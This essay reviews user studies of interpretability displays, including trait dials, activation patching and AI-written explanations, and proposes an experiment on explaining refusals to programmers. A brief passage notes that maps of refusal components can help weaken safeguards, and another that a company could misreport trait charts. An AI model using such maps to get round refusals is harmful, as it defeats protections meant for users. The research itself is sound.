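A developer can tell the programmer that "kill" triggered the refusal without describing the network. If the developer has measured the network, they could add a description, such as a dial showing the prompt's score on the refusal direction or a grid showing the layer at which "Sorry" becomes the most likely next word. Researchers have tested similar displays on people with no training in the field, but the tests covered personality traits, facts and ordinary predictions rather than refusals.

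### Dials for a chatbot's traits

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for people who write the instructions for their own chatbot. To measure empathy, they had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and under instructions to be detached, then subtracted one set's average activation from the other's. Researchers compute the refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction. Projecting the model's activations for a chatbot's instructions onto the empathy direction gives an empathy score. They did the same for seven other traits, including toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), and drew each score as a wedge in a circular chart.

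Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before seeing any scores, they predicted how strongly it would express each trait. The researchers could analyse 15 traits, counting the two ends of each trait separately, and the predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of them. People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

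Some of the scores measured their traits poorly, though. Karny and colleagues checked them against sample instructions that called for each trait at five strengths. The intended strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The hallucination score, rather than people's judgment, may therefore have been wrong when people seemed to overestimate how factual their chatbots would be.

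The 42 people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they revised their instructions about as often as people who saw only definitions of the traits, produced chatbots with similar scores, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), which the researchers attribute to the chart. However, the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone saw a chart.

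### A display that follows the conversation

The same researchers then tested a chart that changes as people talk (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*). The study covered six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a chart. In the second, a third of them again saw only definitions, a third saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart came with a graph of one trait's history and a notice naming the trait that had just changed most.

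The score for a trait is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message and $v$ is the trait's vector. A refusal dial could use the same formula. With the invented refusal direction (3, 4), the "kill" prompt's activation of (3, 3) gives 21/25, or 0.84, and the "stop" prompt's activation of (2, 1) gives 10/25, or 0.40. Karny and colleagues then divide each score by an extreme value from simulated conversations, so that people can compare one trait with another.

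Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The main measure of error was

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(u_t - \bar{s}_t)^2}$$

where $u_t$ is a participant's rating of trait $t$ after the conversation, and $\bar{s}_t$ is the trait's average score during it, both on a scale from −1 to 1. People with either chart had lower errors than people without one (d = −0.36, meaning about a third of a standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would do better than one without it about 60% of the time. The updating chart did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32). The benefit was concentrated in conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose scores moved more than those of an ordinary assistant.

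Over the study, people without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their accuracy did little to justify this. People with a chart did not become more confident. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts temper overconfidence, which is plausible. But the rise was only just significant (p = 0.046), and finding a rise in one group but not in the others doesn't establish that the groups differed.

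### Understanding the chatbot or reading the chart

The error formula uses the same score that the chart displayed, so agreeing with the chart lowered a participant's measured error. Participants' ratings could have improved even if they had learned nothing about the chatbot.

The pattern of results fits this concern. The largest effect (d = −0.49) was on the ratings people made before the conversation, when the chart beside the form showed the numbers that the researchers would score them against. Karny and colleagues treat that comparison mainly as a check that people could read the chart. They argue that nobody could simply copy an answer for the later ratings, because participants had to judge the whole conversation. This answers only part of the objection, because someone can estimate the average from a graph of past scores without knowing what the chatbot wrote. The rating form also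 appeared in the chat area of the same screen, so the chart may still have been visible next to it. One participant with the fixed chart reported having "used the chart to guide ratings and compare behaviors."

Another participant, who asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the updating chart and judged the replies by reading them. This person gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. Its empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the rating counted as a very large error. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, so the participant may have judged the chatbot's behavior correctly despite misjudging its activations.

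In other cases the score did match what people read, so it seems to capture something that shows in the text, at least sometimes. One participant, whose fixed chart showed slight empathy, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The running score, which this participant couldn't see, had turned sharply negative.

In the first conversations, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the scores after they talked to the chatbot than before. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Talking to a chatbot may mislead people about its character, or the scores may miss part of what people notice in its replies. Karny and colleagues found that the scores performed very well against instructions of known strength, but did not compare them with independent readers' opinions of the conversations. Asking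 people who had never seen the chart to rate the same transcripts would help separate the two explanations.

An experiment with a refusal dial could avoid the problem by asking participants to predict whether the model will refuse a new request. The researchers would then compare each prediction with the model's reply instead of with the dial.

### Patching by drag and drop

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where people can run experiments on a model themselves, instead of having to trust what a single number on a dial means. The website displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word produced by decoding the residual stream at that point as if it were the last layer's output, a technique called the logit lens. Users can patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.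 In one example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after the user drags in a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

Before building the website, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students using a programming notebook. Most of those who finished found something interesting but couldn't tell how general it was. One student looking for gender stereotypes gave the model pairs such as "actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know what to conclude about the model from this, and a programmer looking at a grid for one refusal would have the same difficulty.

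Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches the parts of a transformer using a small model. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI, and used one site or the other before taking a test on how language models produce text:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
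| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 35% | 10% |

The difference in test scores is inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which is consistent with a large advantage for Transformer Explainer but at most a small one for PatchLens. One question depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and excluding that question reduced the gap from 1.22 answers to 0.91. Nobody took the test beforehand, and there was no group without a website, so the scores can't show how much participants learned from either site.

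Participants in the two groups rated their own understanding about equally, even though PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%. A company that used these ratings to choose between the two sites would therefore have missed the gap in scores. Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52).

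The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users mostly took question forms from the tutorial and filled in their own material. For example, the tutorial mentioned a favourite colour to test whether the model remembers earlier conversations, and one participant asked, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". The design of the sites explains part of the difference. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests writing new ones, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already loaded. Still, the difference suggests that people with no background in AI will test their own questions on a model if someone has shown them how.

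The programmer could use such a tool to drag cells from "How do I stop a Python process?" into the refused prompt, but might easily misread the result. Replacing the last cell of the last row would always give the first word of the other prompt's reply, whatever had caused the refusal, because no layers remain after it. The programmer could wrongly conclude that the last layer was responsible. Lincroft and colleagues also point out that a researcher would learn something from a swap that changes nothing, but a beginner can't tell it from a broken tool or a bad prompt. One participant spent a long time dragging cells and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

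### When an explanation only feels clear

Adding a written explanation might prevent some of these mistakes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested such explanations with 128 people and seven charts of the kind data scientists use, such as one showing which factors raised a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. Each person saw every chart with and without an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points.

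The study didn't test whether participants understood the model. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding, and recommend adding comprehension checks. The researchers had also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about faulty circuit boards included the claim that similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The circuit-board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points, and one of the largest in trust. A person could reasonably trust the prediction more after reading the statistic without understanding the chart any better.

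*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. Researchers have since begun to measure perceived and actual understanding separately. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for example, reports both its 316 participants' comprehension scores and their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand.

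In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested how well 18 computer science students understood three kinds of display for a 7-billion-parameter model. The displays included a heatmap of influential words and a graph of features, and each came with a written explanation by another model. On average, students answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, whatever their experience with language models. The explanations may have helped beginners catch up, as Eidt and Feldhus argue, or the questions may have been easy. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the scores how much the explanations helped. In interviews, some students found the heatmaps confusing and the main graph overwhelming, and they often relied on the person running the session for help.

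The ELIA website also checks its own texts, and between 87% and 100% of the statements passed, depending on the display. But the check can approve claims that the data don't support. In one example, the text described a strong link between a full stop and the word "It", and added that "the model recognized the need to start a new sentence". The checker marked the whole statement as verified because the two tokens' scores were above a threshold, even though the scores supported only the link and the claim about what the model had recognised was a guess.

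People also infer more from highlighted text than the highlights show. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues asked people to use the strength of each word's highlighting to judge how important the word had been to a model (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022). Their answers were also affected by word length, sentence length and how many examples they had already seen. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports similar distortions for Wikipedia text, including when the highlights were random. The programmer could therefore think "kill" and "process" were unequally important even if the model had given them equal weight.

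Lincroft and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this research, that people see highlighted words as causes even when the model did not rely on them. This goes slightly beyond the experiments, which measured judgments of importance. Still, the programmer might naturally take a red "kill" as the cause of the refusal. If the developer hasn't tested the word by replacing it, they should say so next to the highlight, because a warning on another page is easy to miss.

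### What to show to whom

For most refusals, the programmer needs to know which words caused the refusal and which rule applied, if there was one. An explanation such as "The model refused because of the word 'kill'. It answered when we replaced that word with 'stop'" would be enough, if the developer had tested the replacement. A list of attention heads would add nothing the programmer could act on.

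The user studies give some support for keeping the explanation this short. The graph of features overwhelmed some of Eidt and Feldhus's students, although they were studying computer science. PatchLens users rarely complained about jargon, probably because the tutorial taught them almost none. Users who want more detail could open it separately, as PatchLens users do by clicking on a cell.

An auditor needs the evidence that the short explanation leaves out, including the components the developer tested, the size of each effect, the results for random components, the prompts, the unedited replies and the exact version of the model. The record should also include failed tests, because a developer who tried 50 heads and reported only the one that worked would mislead the auditor.

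Someone also has to check that what users see matches what the model computed. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the sycophancy shown on a chart to make its chatbot look safer. Users could not detect this because they have no access to the activations. A company could also misreport a refusal dial, or even a plain statement about the word "kill", although the programmer can at least test that statement by changing the word.

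Detailed maps of the components behind refusals can also help people weaken a model's safeguards. This is a reason to give auditors controlled access to the maps rather than share them with everyone.

### An experiment with real refusals

None of this research shows whether an accurate account of a refusal helps people more than an inaccurate one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on other AI systems. Earlier studies showed that wrong explanations can make people and AI systems perform worse together, but this could have been because people changed how much they relied on the system, rather than because they understood it less well. In other work, people given more correct explanations sometimes understood less, possibly because those explanations were more complicated.

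For refusals, researchers could compare a tested cause with a false one, with a plain reason of the kind models often give, and with no reason. They would need an open model, so that they could check each cause by patching as well as by rewording, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Each participant would join one of four groups:

| Group | What participants read after the refusal | "How do I kill a Java process?" | "How do I restart a Python process?" |
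|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful attribution | The word "kill" caused this refusal | Suggests a refusal | Suggests an answer |
| False attribution | The word "Python" caused this refusal | Suggests an answer | Suggests a refusal |
| Plain reason | This request could lead to harm | Unclear | Unclear |
| No reason | Nothing beyond the refusal | Unclear | Unclear |

The three explanations should have about the same length and tone, and none should praise the model or give statistics about its accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the content or the presentation had made the difference.

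Participants would make their predictions twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, predicts the new answer, and then predicts it again with an explanation. Hong and Roth also used two rounds in their test with yes-or-no questions. People may improve in the second round just by thinking again, so the important comparison is between each group's improvement and that of the group given no reason.

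The score should give refusals and answers equal weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{refusals predicted correctly}}{\text{all refusals}} + \frac{\text{answers predicted correctly}}{\text{all answers}}\right)$$

Someone who always predicts a refusal is right every time the model refuses and wrong every time it answers, for a score of 50%. Random guessing also scores 50% on average. The researchers check predictions against the model's actual replies, so the explanation can stay on the screen without revealing the correct prediction.

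The experiment would need about 120 people in each of its four groups, or 480 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as big as the one in Karny and colleagues' second study (d = 0.36). Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

Even an accurate attribution explains only one decision, so the new requests should range from close rewordings to quite different sentences that contain the same word, with a separate score for each kind. If the faithful attribution helped only with close rewordings, a company could offer it as advice on rephrasing but not as a description of what the model refuses.

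The false attribution could make people's predictions worse, especially if they already predict well. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and had other models use the explanations to make predictions. The explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones worse, because the explanations confidently described effects that often did not occur. The first round of predictions would show whether this also happens to people. Asking everyone to rate their satisfaction and understanding would show whether ratings differ between true and false attributions.

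A fifth group could read the faithful attribution and also see a refusal dial or the heads the researchers tested. If this group predicted no better than the people who read only the sentence about "kill", there would be little reason to show users the inside of the model, even if auditors found it useful.
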